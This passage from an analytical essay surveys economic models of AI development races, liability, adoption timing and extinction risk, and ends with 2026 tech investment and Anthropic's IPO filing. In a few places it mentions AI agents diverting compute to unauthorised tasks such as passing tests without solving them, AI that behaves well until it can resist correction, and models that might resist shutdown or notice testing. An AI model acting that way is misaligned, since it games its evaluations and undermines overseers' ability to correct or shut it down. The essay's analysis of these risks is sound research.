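Suppose the investment I is 10, the chance of success p is 0.8, and the damage D that a disaster would do to each rival is 100. Racing starts once the prize is worth 12.5. Counting its own expected loss from a disaster, however, the leader breaks even only when the prize reaches (10 + 20) / 0.8 = 37.5. The two rivals together break even at (10 + 40) / 0.8 = 62.5, because a disaster would hurt both. Tan calls the range in which rivals deploy at an expected loss to themselves, here from 12.5 to 37.5, the "suicide region". With a prize of 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20, so each would rather lead.

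Rivals in this model consider the chance that their AI fails but not how much harm the failure would do. If the disaster were ten times as harmful, racing would still start at 12.5, while the leader's break-even point would rise to 262.5. The probability of disaster matters because a failed AI wins no prize. If p, the chance of avoiding disaster, fell to 0.5, racing would start at 20.

A larger potential disaster can speed up the race if each rival thinks the other is less careful. Suppose a developer believes that its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance. It thinks that leading would make the disaster less likely, so it starts racing once the prize reaches 6.25. If it gave the rival's AI only a 70% chance, it would deploy even with no prize. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who heads the developer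 OpenAI. He concludes that a serious but survivable AI accident might speed up the race, and wouldn't slow it unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that somebody will deploy. At a prize of 20, both rivals would get zero if neither deployed, which is better than losing 14. A developer that waits expects to lose 20 if its rival deploys and nothing if its rival also waits, so deploying is better only if the chance that the rival deploys is above 70%. If the disaster were ten times as bad, that chance would have to be above 97%. A larger disaster therefore deters a developer that has some real hope that its rival will also hold back.

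Tan accepts that restraint can be stable before a race begins. He cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found in a 2025 study for the research organisation RAND that two rivals can sustain cooperation if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. His own model is meant for a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. That assumption may fit governments that deeply distrust each other better than companies with a common regulator.

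Tan's model also doesn't measure the option value of waiting. The value of AI fluctuates over time in the model, but Tan finds the thresholds by comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves valuing the option to later work. So the model illustrates how the prospect of a shared disaster can fail to deter developers, but not how much competition it takes to outweigh the benefits of waiting to learn more.

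### How much liability would stop the race

The two versions disagree about how much liability it would take to close the suicide region. In the December draft, Tan added a private penalty, P, which the leader pays if a disaster happens. He gave this condition for the penalty to be large enough, with S as the follower's share of the prize:

P ≥ S × (I + (1 − p)D) / (1 − S)

If the winner takes everything, S is zero and the condition requires no penalty. That contradicts the rest of the model, in which rivals without a penalty start racing at 12.5, far below the leader's break-even point of 37.5. The draft's payoffs imply that the penalty must be at least D, which is 100 in the example.

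In the current version, Tan uses a stricter standard, under which racing should start only when the two rivals together break even. The penalty then has to be 2D, or 200, because (10 + 0.2 × 200) / 0.8 = 62.5. He acknowledges that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin as collateral. He considers the rule more useful for survivable disasters, and notes that a smaller penalty would still delay the race somewhat.

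He also wants developers to deposit the money before release and to lose it if they deploy without a safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. His equation doesn't quite match this proposal, because in it the developer pays the penalty only if a disaster happens. If the developer were certain to lose its deposit, a deposit of 40 would have the same effect as a 20% chance of paying a penalty of 200. The smaller sum is much more practical, although it would still be enormous for a global disaster.

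### Speed, safety and the number of competitors

In Tan's model, rivals decide only when to deploy. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms decide how to divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to end in catastrophe.

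If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. The three economists also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI until the market reaches a critical size, beyond which they expect to lose but race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school at Dziuda's university, reports her explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate". Her reasoning is close to Tan's, except that here firms' spending can also make the race safer or more dangerous.

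Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. Below a critical number of firms, extra resources make a catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives, because firms can do more safety work alongside their research, while above that number they make one more likely. Restricting computing power could therefore be counterproductive in an industry with few firms. Similarly, a new round of funding could make a developer's work safer or more dangerous, depending on how many rivals it has.

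The effect of additional competitors is less certain than this model suggests. An earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), models players who compete for a prize through an unsafe activity that destroys them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger arises only when there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. The two models, which share an author, reach opposite conclusions about the effect of a third or fourth competitor, so a regulator would need to know which is closer to the AI industry before encouraging mergers.

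Racing at a loss would also explain why AI executives sometimes ask for regulation while spending billions on development. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as suggesting that firms may want common rules to reduce the pressure to cut safety. Under this interpretation, the executives' warnings can be sincere even though the risk doesn't stop them from developing AI.

### Why investors may fund too much AI capacity, or too little

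A developer can race only if somebody pays for its computers. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines the decision to pay for them in a model of a whole economy, where wages, prices and investment adjust together. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

Firms in his model hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents do useful work but divert some capacity to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. If all the agents together divert an amount X, the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income is:

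q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

Here ξ measures how strongly diversion adds to the danger. Each investor takes wages and this danger as given, because one firm's capacity is too small to affect either.

Pinter gives three reasons why investors install too much capacity in a single-sector economy. First, when all firms expand together, they bid up wages. Useful AI work needs human labour, so it becomes less profitable, and the agents divert more. Second, the extra diversion makes a disaster more likely, which lowers the profit the agents can expect from useful work but not their reward for diversion, so they divert still more. The third reason is the greater chance of the disaster itself. In Pinter's illustration, investors install one unit of capacity, although 0.86 would be best for society. The last small addition costs 0.200 per unit but brings society benefits of only 0.141.

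Investors in Pinter's model know about the danger, but it doesn't change what they pay for a claim on given profits. If a disaster halves everyone's income, it also halves the dividends from AI. But under the preferences Pinter assumes, people with half as much to spend value each dollar twice as much, so the two effects cancel. An investor who fears a disaster might therefore pay no less for the shares. This result depends on those preferences, and it requires survivors who can spend the dividends, so it doesn't apply to extinction.

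With two sectors, the market can also provide too little AI capacity. Suppose one sector makes software and the other makes devices, and customers need both. If device makers add AI capacity, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce and expensive. Useful work on software then pays better, so the agents there divert less. Device makers ignore this benefit when they invest because they don't receive it.

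In Pinter's main example, agents divert 61% of the capacity in one sector and 0.25% in the other. Society would gain from slightly less capacity in the first sector and slightly more in the second, so a small charge on AI capacity in this example improves welfare if it falls on the first sector and reduces it if it falls on the second. Pinter then tried 27 combinations of the agents' reward settings, and a small expansion of the second sector raised welfare in 25 of them. In 11 of those 25, welfare rose even though total diversion also rose, because the gain in production outweighed the extra risk.

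Investors hold back in the second sector because other firms receive part of the benefit, not because they fear the danger, and better information about the danger would not change that. The shortage disappears if customers can easily replace one product with the other. The excess investment in the one-sector economy is more robust. For instance, if firms hire their workers before the agents allocate capacity, the wage effect on investment disappears, but the two effects of the greater danger remain and investment is still too high.

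None of this shows how large the excess is. Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, and their central answers imply that agents currently divert little capacity and that the common danger adds little to that amount. He treats this as exploratory, and language models' guesses are weak evidence about the economy.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The strongest claims about racing assume that the winner takes nearly everything, that leader and follower suffer equally, and that the leader faces no legal or reputational cost of its own. Tan's model makes it possible to change these assumptions one at a time. If the follower keeps a share S of the prize, the leader and follower lose D₁ and D₂ in a disaster, and the leader also pays a penalty P, racing starts at:

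V = [I + (1 − p)(D₁ − D₂ + P)] / [p(1 − 2S)]

The table compares the original disaster with one ten times as costly, using the same cost of 10 and 80% chance of a safe AI.

| Assumption | Racing starts at, disaster costs 100 | Racing starts at, disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tan's original case | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Follower keeps 25% of the prize | 25 | 25 |
| Leader pays a penalty of 50, which is all it can afford | 25 | 25 |
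| Leader pays a penalty of half the disaster's cost | 25 | 137.5 |
| Follower suffers half as much as the leader | 25 | 137.5 |

For the smaller disaster, each of the four changes doubles the prize needed to start a race. But if the follower keeps part of the prize, or the leader can pay only a fixed amount, a larger disaster doesn't raise that threshold further. The second case is Shavell's problem, because a firm can't pay more than its assets even when the disaster does far more harm than they could cover. The size of the disaster matters only when the leader's loss grows with it and exceeds the follower's.

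The leader and follower are most likely to suffer equally in an extinction. After a severe accident that people survive, the responsible developer would probably lose more than its rivals, because victims would sue it and customers would leave. It is also possible that the leader could protect itself better than the follower could, in which case racing would start earlier than in the original case. A government ban on the whole industry would harm every developer and restore the equal suffering that Tan assumes.

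A country that gains a decisive military advantage could more plausibly win almost everything than a company that sells a slightly better model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Choi and colleagues assume instead that the first firm to release wins a larger share of the market, but not all of it. The firm gains this advantage because its users supply data that improves the product, its own AI helps build the next version, and customers find it costly to switch.

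In one model, two firms each choose whether to release a system now or test it privately first. If the system turns out to be unsafe after release, the firm can withdraw it and prevent further harm. At lower levels of risk, the firms may release too early for fear of losing customers. As the risk rises, each would rather let the other try the technology on the public first, so too few release. At a high enough risk, neither does. Firms in the model therefore don't always race, even when they pay for only part of the harm. But because the model assumes that withdrawing a system prevents further harm, it doesn't cover a disaster that is irreversible from the start.

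Reputation restrains developers to some extent, though probably more for ordinary failures than for catastrophic ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to spend a good deal on preventing many kinds of accident, since a safer product is often also a better one. It also finds that they neglect research into possible catastrophes, and cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers can notice that a model often makes mistakes much more easily than they can notice that one company is slightly less likely to cause a disaster that has never happened.

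In Pinter's one-sector model, each investor is too small to affect the danger, and there is no prize for being first. The excess investment therefore doesn't depend on a race, and sharing a prize wouldn't remove it. It would disappear if firms could stop their agents from diverting capacity.

### When slowing down makes the race safer

In Tan's model, the follower can't make anyone safer by holding back, because the leader deploys regardless. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a different result by letting each firm's pace affect the danger. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, and each can see the other's progress. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits.

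Whether two rival firms race depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters would occur in a race. Let α be how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, β how strongly its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping to the pace of safety research is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and racing at full speed regardless of the danger is not. Between these two values, either outcome is possible.

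In one of their illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced firms that start level with safety research each earn 0.40 if both advance at its pace, and about 0.34 if both race. But a firm that slows down while its rival races earns slightly less than if it raced too, so a race can continue even though both firms would prefer restraint.

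At a hazard above 1, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Because the leader is ahead, it determines how far AI outruns safety research, and a period without danger is worth more to it than the part of its lead it gives up. Faster safety research also makes restraint easier. If g were 0.9, the cut-offs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

So a disaster that hurts both firms can deter them if it is likely enough, contrary to what Tan's model suggests. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their lost profits, so in their model a disaster that bankrupts both firms deters them as much as one that kills everybody. If firms also gave some weight to the public's losses, restraint would be easier to sustain.

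In this model, the leader also keeps racing if AI is already far ahead of safety research, because it would lose too much by pausing long enough for safety to catch up. At intermediate hazards, restraint also depends on firms finding out quickly when a rival cheats. A developer that can hide a more advanced model inside the company for long enough can build a lead before its rival responds.

Both firms also know how large the hazard is, but real developers don't. A developer that plans for the worst credible estimate of the hazard might slow down while a more optimistic rival races. In Polborn's model, where nobody knows how much danger is too much, the most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of danger can persist.

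## Whether holding back is right for society

A hospital that puts off buying an AI system may be protecting its patients or depriving them of better care. Deterrence is a problem only when it stops or delays a project that society should want. Economists have reached opposite conclusions about how fast AI should spread, largely because they make different assumptions about how people would discover the danger.

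### The case for going slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can replace an old technology with AI. AI improves faster, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. After a disaster, sectors go back to the old technology if they can, but some are stuck with AI and suffer the damage for good. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of language models even after finding that they harm learning.

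Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, and people learn only by seeing whether one happens. Let μ be the chance that one is still to come, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive. In each year without a disaster, μ falls by about λμ(1 − μ). In the paper's illustration, μ starts at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI researchers, and λ is 5%. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to 8%, and after 40 years to 3%.

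A sector should use AI when:

N − O > μλη × [ O / (ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)N / (ρ − g_N) ]

The sector produces N a year with AI and O a year with the old technology, and these amounts grow at rates g_N and g_O. After a disaster, AI does d dollars of damage for every dollar it produces. The chance that a sector can't switch back is η, and society discounts the future at rate ρ. The left side is the gain from using AI this year. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector stuck, multiplied by the cost of being stuck forever.

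In the illustration, ρ is 4%, the old technology improves by 2% a year and η is one half, so the chance of getting stuck in the first year is 20% × 5% × 50%, or 0.5%. In a sector where the damage would exactly cancel what AI produces, getting stuck would mean losing the old technology's output for good, which is worth 50 times a year's output. A 0.5% chance of that loss is equivalent to losing 25% of a year's output, so the sector should use AI from the start only if AI produces at least 25% more than the old technology. The two technologies start out equally good, so even this sector should wait.

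Over time, AI's advantage over the old technology grows, and a disaster becomes less likely the longer none occurs. The best path is therefore gradual, with the safest sectors switching to AI first and the most dangerous last. The table shows the formula's results for sectors where the damage ranges from one to five times AI's output, at two rates of improvement in AI.

| Years without a disaster | Best share of sectors, AI improves 2.6% a year | Share that firms choose | Best share of sectors, AI improves 3.8% a year | Share that firms choose |
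|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If AI improves faster, the first sectors should adopt it after about 9 years instead of 18. But from about year 22 adoption should be slower, and the last sector should switch after 59 years instead of 43, because the damage grows with AI's abilities. In a sector where the damage is twice AI's output, the extra loss from being stuck with AI is 71 times a year's output if AI improves by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it improves by 3.8%. Waiting a year loses only that year's extra output. At the faster rate, this sector should not adopt AI until the chance of disaster is below 8%, however productive AI already is.

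This result depends heavily on sectors being unable to ever abandon AI once they adopt it. If sectors could abandon it after ten years, the same cost would be about 9 times a year's output at the slower rate of improvement and 10 times at the faster one, so faster improvement would be little reason to wait. The result also requires the damage to exceed AI's output. In sectors where the damage is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be faster when AI improves faster.

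Private firms in the model use the same formula but count only the damage they would bear themselves. In the illustration, firms in the safest sectors bear all of the damage, while those in the most dangerous bear less than half. At the slower rate of improvement, all firms have switched after about 31 years, which is 12 years too early. Firms may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

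A tax on using AI could make up the difference. In a sector where the damage is four times AI's output and the firm would bear half of it, the right tax at the slower rate starts at 71% of AI's output and falls to 19% after 30 years without a disaster. Governments would need to know a great deal about each sector to set such taxes. A single tax for all sectors would slow adoption but couldn't correct the order in which sectors adopt AI, so the two economists also suggest keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

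All of this concerns adopters, because the model takes AI's progress as given and leaves out the developers who produce it. The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the sectors that use AI, so a sector that holds back is safe. But an engineered virus or an AI system beyond human control would harm people whether or not their employers used AI.

### When only use reveals the harm

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects to the idea that people can learn about harms by waiting. His paper *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024; published in *Economic Policy* in 2025) calls this "lab learning". It works for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same inside and outside the laboratory, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless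 in a short test and still change how millions of people behave. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the research, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before release.

Suppose that using an AI system everywhere would bring society $10 billion a year in benefits, but there is a 20% chance that it would also do $100 billion a year in damage. The expected result is a loss of $10 billion a year, so society should not use the system without better information.

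In the first of two years, society can wait, use the system in a tenth of workplaces, or use it everywhere. Suppose first that free research will show by the end of that year whether the system is harmful. Society can then use the system everywhere in the second year if it is safe and nowhere if it is not. This plan is worth 80% of $10 billion, or $8 billion. Waiting is best because the limited trial has an expected cost of $1 billion and would provide no information beyond what the research provides.

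Now suppose research can't reveal anything about the risk, but a trial of the system in a tenth of workplaces can. If society waits, it will know no more a year later and still shouldn't use the system. If it runs the trial, it gains the $8 billion at an expected cost of $1 billion.

| What society does in the first year | Expected value if research reveals the danger | Expected value if only use reveals it |
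|---|---|---|
| Waits | $8 billion | $0 |
| Uses the system in a tenth of workplaces | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Uses the system everywhere | −$2 billion | −$2 billion |

A pause is worth $8 billion if researchers can use it to find the problem and nothing if they can't, even though the system is equally dangerous in both cases.

Gans's own model is less favourable to small trials because he assumes that the chance of a warning is proportional to how widely people use AI. Using a harmful system in a tenth of workplaces would then have only a one in ten chance of revealing the harm. With the figures above, his payoffs give the following rules for the first year.

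| | Use everywhere if the chance of harm is | Use in part | Don't use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can learn anything | below 10% | never | above 10% |
| Use reveals harm, and society can stop using AI | below 18% | never | above 18% |
| Use reveals harm, but society can't stop using AI | below 5% | from 5% to 12% | above 12% |

When society can stop using an AI system, the chance to learn from using it strengthens the case for deploying it quickly. At a 15% chance of harm, using the system everywhere loses an expected $5 billion in the first year, but society then knows whether to continue, and a safe system earns $10 billion in the second year. When society can't stop, the chance to learn makes optimists more cautious and some pessimists more willing to use AI. At an 8% chance of harm, a society that could learn nothing from use would use AI everywhere, but the society in Gans's model would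 use it in 64% of workplaces and expand if no warning came. At 11%, the society that could learn nothing would not use AI at all, but the one in Gans's model would use it in 45% of workplaces.

*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a newspaper-style commentary, recommends more small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage. That advice makes more sense if small trials reveal more than Gans's model assumes. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use may help people learn, and name such experiments as a subject for future research. The two sides therefore disagree less about values than about how much a laboratory test, a trial or a full release would reveal.

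### What a catastrophe would have to be like

Gans considered fairly ordinary harms, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. Learning by use could work against a catastrophe only if warning signs appeared at a small scale and people could stop the danger once they noticed it.

In the example, a trial in a tenth of workplaces always exposes a harmful system. If it sometimes failed to, society would sometimes adopt a harmful system everywhere. The trial is worth running only if it would expose a harmful system at least 61% of the time. A trial may be that reliable for software that misreads scans, since doctors can count its mistakes. It is much less likely to be that reliable for an AI system that behaves well until it has enough power to resist correction, or for one that would cause harm only when a terrorist asks for its help.

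The trial must also limit the damage a failure could do. In the example, a harmful system used in a tenth of workplaces does a tenth of the damage, or $10 billion. If a failure during the trial could do more than $45 billion of damage, society should not run the trial, even though it would always reveal the danger. An accident that spreads beyond the workplaces using the system would easily exceed this limit, and no trial is small enough if one failure could kill everyone.

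Governments and companies can help meet these conditions. Gans suggests investing in ways to limit harm once it appears, such as stronger cybersecurity and regulators who can act quickly. He also wants public money to support several AI designs, so that people can switch if the dominant one proves harmful. He cites nuclear power as a warning, because military needs shaped the early choice of reactors and later made it hard to change to safer or more efficient designs.

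Regulators also don't know how dangerous a developer believes its own model to be. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that a tax on the harm cannot fully solve this problem when developers disagree about the risk and the regulator can't see what they believe. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a model needs a controlled trial, then use the results to decide whether the developer may release the model or must withdraw it. Their rule covers the developer's decision, which Acemoglu and Lensman leave out, but a trial helps only if the danger appears during it.

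By contrast, Gans (2024) finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that, in many situations, making firms liable after harm occurs works better than restricting them beforehand. This applies to harms that firms can afford to pay for, but not to catastrophic failures.

### Growth and the risk of extinction

Society can't learn from an extinction, so the only choice is whether the benefits of AI justify the risk. The Stanford economist Charles Jones examines that choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024). He starts with an AI that raises people's consumption by 10% for each year of use, but also has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each of those years.

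American safety policy implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. Running the AI for a year therefore costs 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and is worth doing because it brings a gain of 10%. But as people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and an extra year of life matters more. They should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the cost then equals the gain.

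How soon people should stop running the AI depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number, γ. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. When γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much, and accept a 33% total risk of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%.

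If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year's loss is 12% and its gain is only 10%, so people should never switch the AI on, whichever value of γ is right. Expert estimates of the risk differ by much more than a factor of two.

In a second model, people decide once whether to adopt AI, and the whole risk of extinction comes at that moment. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

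| γ | Consumption grows 10% a year | Consumption grows 10% a year and lives double in length | Consumption becomes unlimited at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the row for γ = 2, the future without AI is worth 325 on the scale of Jones's formula. Growth of 10% a year raises that to about 342, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. Even unlimited consumption raises the value only to 350, because more goods can make a person only so much better off. But if AI also halves the death rate, the future is worth 458 and the acceptable risk rises to 29%.

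Longer lives account for nearly all of that last figure. If AI halved the death rate without speeding up growth, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 26%. Jones explains that extra years of life don't lose value the way extra goods do. For an individual, dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are the same loss, so a large enough cut in the risk of dying of cancer can make up for a sizeable chance of dying in a catastrophe.

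If γ is 2 or 3, the median AI researcher's estimate of a 10% risk is too high to accept for growth alone, but well below the highest acceptable risk if AI doubles the length of life. If γ is 2 and AI cut the death rate by a tenth instead of halving it, the highest acceptable risk would be just under 10%.

These figures should be treated with caution. In Jones's second model, society must either take the whole risk now or give up the benefits forever, but he notes that it may be better to delay until AI is safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online extension of his work, adds the option of a pause. Its results, corrected in August 2025 for a coding error, show that a pause is the best choice in some cases. Specialised medical AI that adds little to the danger might also lengthen lives, in which case longer lives would be no reason to accept the risk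 from more general systems.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse because it also ends every future generation. When AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk, from 7.1% to 3.1% in one of his examples with unlimited consumption and γ at 2. But if AI also doubles the length of life, the added weight raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because the many people of the future would live longer too. A result that extreme is probably a better reason to doubt how the model adds up future lives than to gamble on extinction.

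Even people who agreed about the odds would also disagree about whether to take the gamble. Someone poor has much more to gain from higher consumption and might accept a risk that a rich person would refuse. In slides from August 2025, Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are less averse to risk than most people. If so, the people who decide whether to build AI may be accepting a gamble that most of those exposed to it would refuse.

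### Paying to reduce the danger

Society can also go ahead with AI while spending money to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on preventing a death. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the United States produces per person in a year. Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arise, that $100,000 comes to 5% to 10% of national income a year.

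Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output, mostly by staying at home and closing businesses, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. This suggests that people will give up a lot to avoid a risk of this size, though Jones doesn't claim that they gave up the right amount.

The calculation so far assumes that money can buy complete safety. In his model, spending removes only part of the danger, and each further dollar achieves less than the last:

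Remaining risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−ax)

Here, δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the largest share of it that spending could remove, x is the amount spent and a measures how well the spending works. In the main case, the risk starts at 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's national income would lower it to 0.75%. People choose how much to spend each year for ten years, and they care only about their own lives.

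Even with such modest returns, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of national income a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the risk starts at only 0.5%, the best choice is to spend 8.3%.

Jones doesn't know the right values either, so he ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including a starting risk between zero and 2%. Spending at least 1% of national income a year was worthwhile in 65% of the runs, and worthwhile spending averaged 8.1%. The 65% figure rises to 87% if the starting risk can be as high as 10%, and to 84% if the range stays at zero to 2% but people also care about one future generation as large as their own.

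In a third of the original runs, however, the best amount to spend was zero. In the main case, the first dollar buys roughly three dollars' worth of safety. If spending worked only a fifth as well, the first dollar would buy about 60 cents' worth, and people would do better to keep it. The 65% is the share of Jones's assumed values that justify the spending, not the probability that a real programme would be worth the money. Nobody has measured how much safety a billion dollars of research buys, and there might be too few good projects to absorb a sudden increase in funding.

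In his slides, Jones makes a more modest proposal, calling it "straightforward to justify" spending a third of 1% of national income, about $100 billion a year, on AI safety. That seems the safer conclusion. It also suggests that society can invest too little in making AI safe while investing too much in making it powerful, since developers receive little of the benefit of safety research.

Jones assumes in this paper that somebody will develop AI, so he doesn't ask whether to stop. But he lists slowing down among the measures to discuss, and part of the cost of reducing the risk could come from going more slowly, as it did in the pandemic. A delay that cost 1% of national income a year would be as good a use of the money as research costing the same amount if it reduced the risk by as much.

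### Which kinds of hesitation are costly

The economists' recommendations differ on where information about the danger comes from, whether people can reverse the harm, and whether the benefits include longer lives.

| | How people learn about the danger | Whether people can reverse the harm | Whether longer lives count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | In some sectors | No |
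| Gans | By using AI | He compares both cases | No |
| Jones | They know the odds from the start | No, because everyone dies | Yes, and they can change the answer |

These are partly questions of fact, and the answers differ between AI systems. For example, doctors can count the mistakes made by software that helps radiologists read scans, a hospital can go back to human readers if it keeps enough of them, and the benefit is longer lives. In the models, all three facts favour early use on a limited scale. A hospital that refuses even a trial because it fears AI in general is probably making a serious mistake, and so is any hospital that waits for another to go first. Because hospitals can learn from another's trial without paying for it, there may be too few trials even if nobody is afraid.

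A developer about to release a far more capable model for anyone to download is in nearly the opposite position. Laboratory tests can reveal at least some of the model's dangerous abilities in advance, so the developer can learn from a delay. Nobody can recall the model after its release. It may help to cure diseases, but most of those cures would still be possible if it were released a year later. In the economic models, waiting is the better choice in this case for as long as the tests keep producing new information.

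If fear of catastrophe makes hospitals delay using AI while competition keeps developers from slowing down, the delay happens where it helps society least. It is harder to judge whether society benefits when investors hold back, because the same data centre can train a dangerous model or run thousands of harmless ones.

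## What developers and investors have done

Fear of catastrophe has not visibly slowed spending on the most advanced AI. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $496.7 billion on data centres and other fixed assets, 93% more than a year earlier, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Some of that money went on assets unrelated to AI. The four companies will probably spend up to $740 billion over the full year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times article. Bank of America expects the largest data-centre operators to spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

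The four companies' investments used up almost all the cash their businesses generated over the nine months. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back shares, and together with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle they sold $218 billion in bonds. The four companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after they published their third-quarter results, but Finance.ua attributes the fall to the cost of the investments rather than to any danger from AI.

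### A record share sale with a warning attached

In November 2026, Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, according to the Associated Press in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Private sales to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others brought the total above $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors sought nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. The shares fell as much as 11% below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune.

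Anthropic had warned the buyers in its securities filing, which used 93 of its 335 pages to describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It told investors that its models might resist being shut down, and that a catastrophic incident might be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. Anthropic also acknowledged in the draft filing that models may notice when the company is testing them, which limits how well it can judge their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

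Companies planning to list their shares routinely describe everything that might go wrong, so a long list of risks is weak evidence of what managers believe. But Anthropic employees, including Evan Hubinger, had been giving similar warnings in public. In September, one researcher resigned and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Nearly all the large investors who bought shares in November must have known about the danger.

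Investors had reasons to buy anyway. Limited liability capped their possible loss at the $83 they paid for each share. The risk of extinction gave them even less reason to avoid the shares, because extinction would make every other investment worthless too. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writing that the company's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

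The filing also contains evidence about Anthropic's own decisions. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, and that it can't cancel most of these contracts. A firm that valued the option to wait would try to avoid such commitments. Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to automate its own research. That expectation is another example of the fear of preemption.

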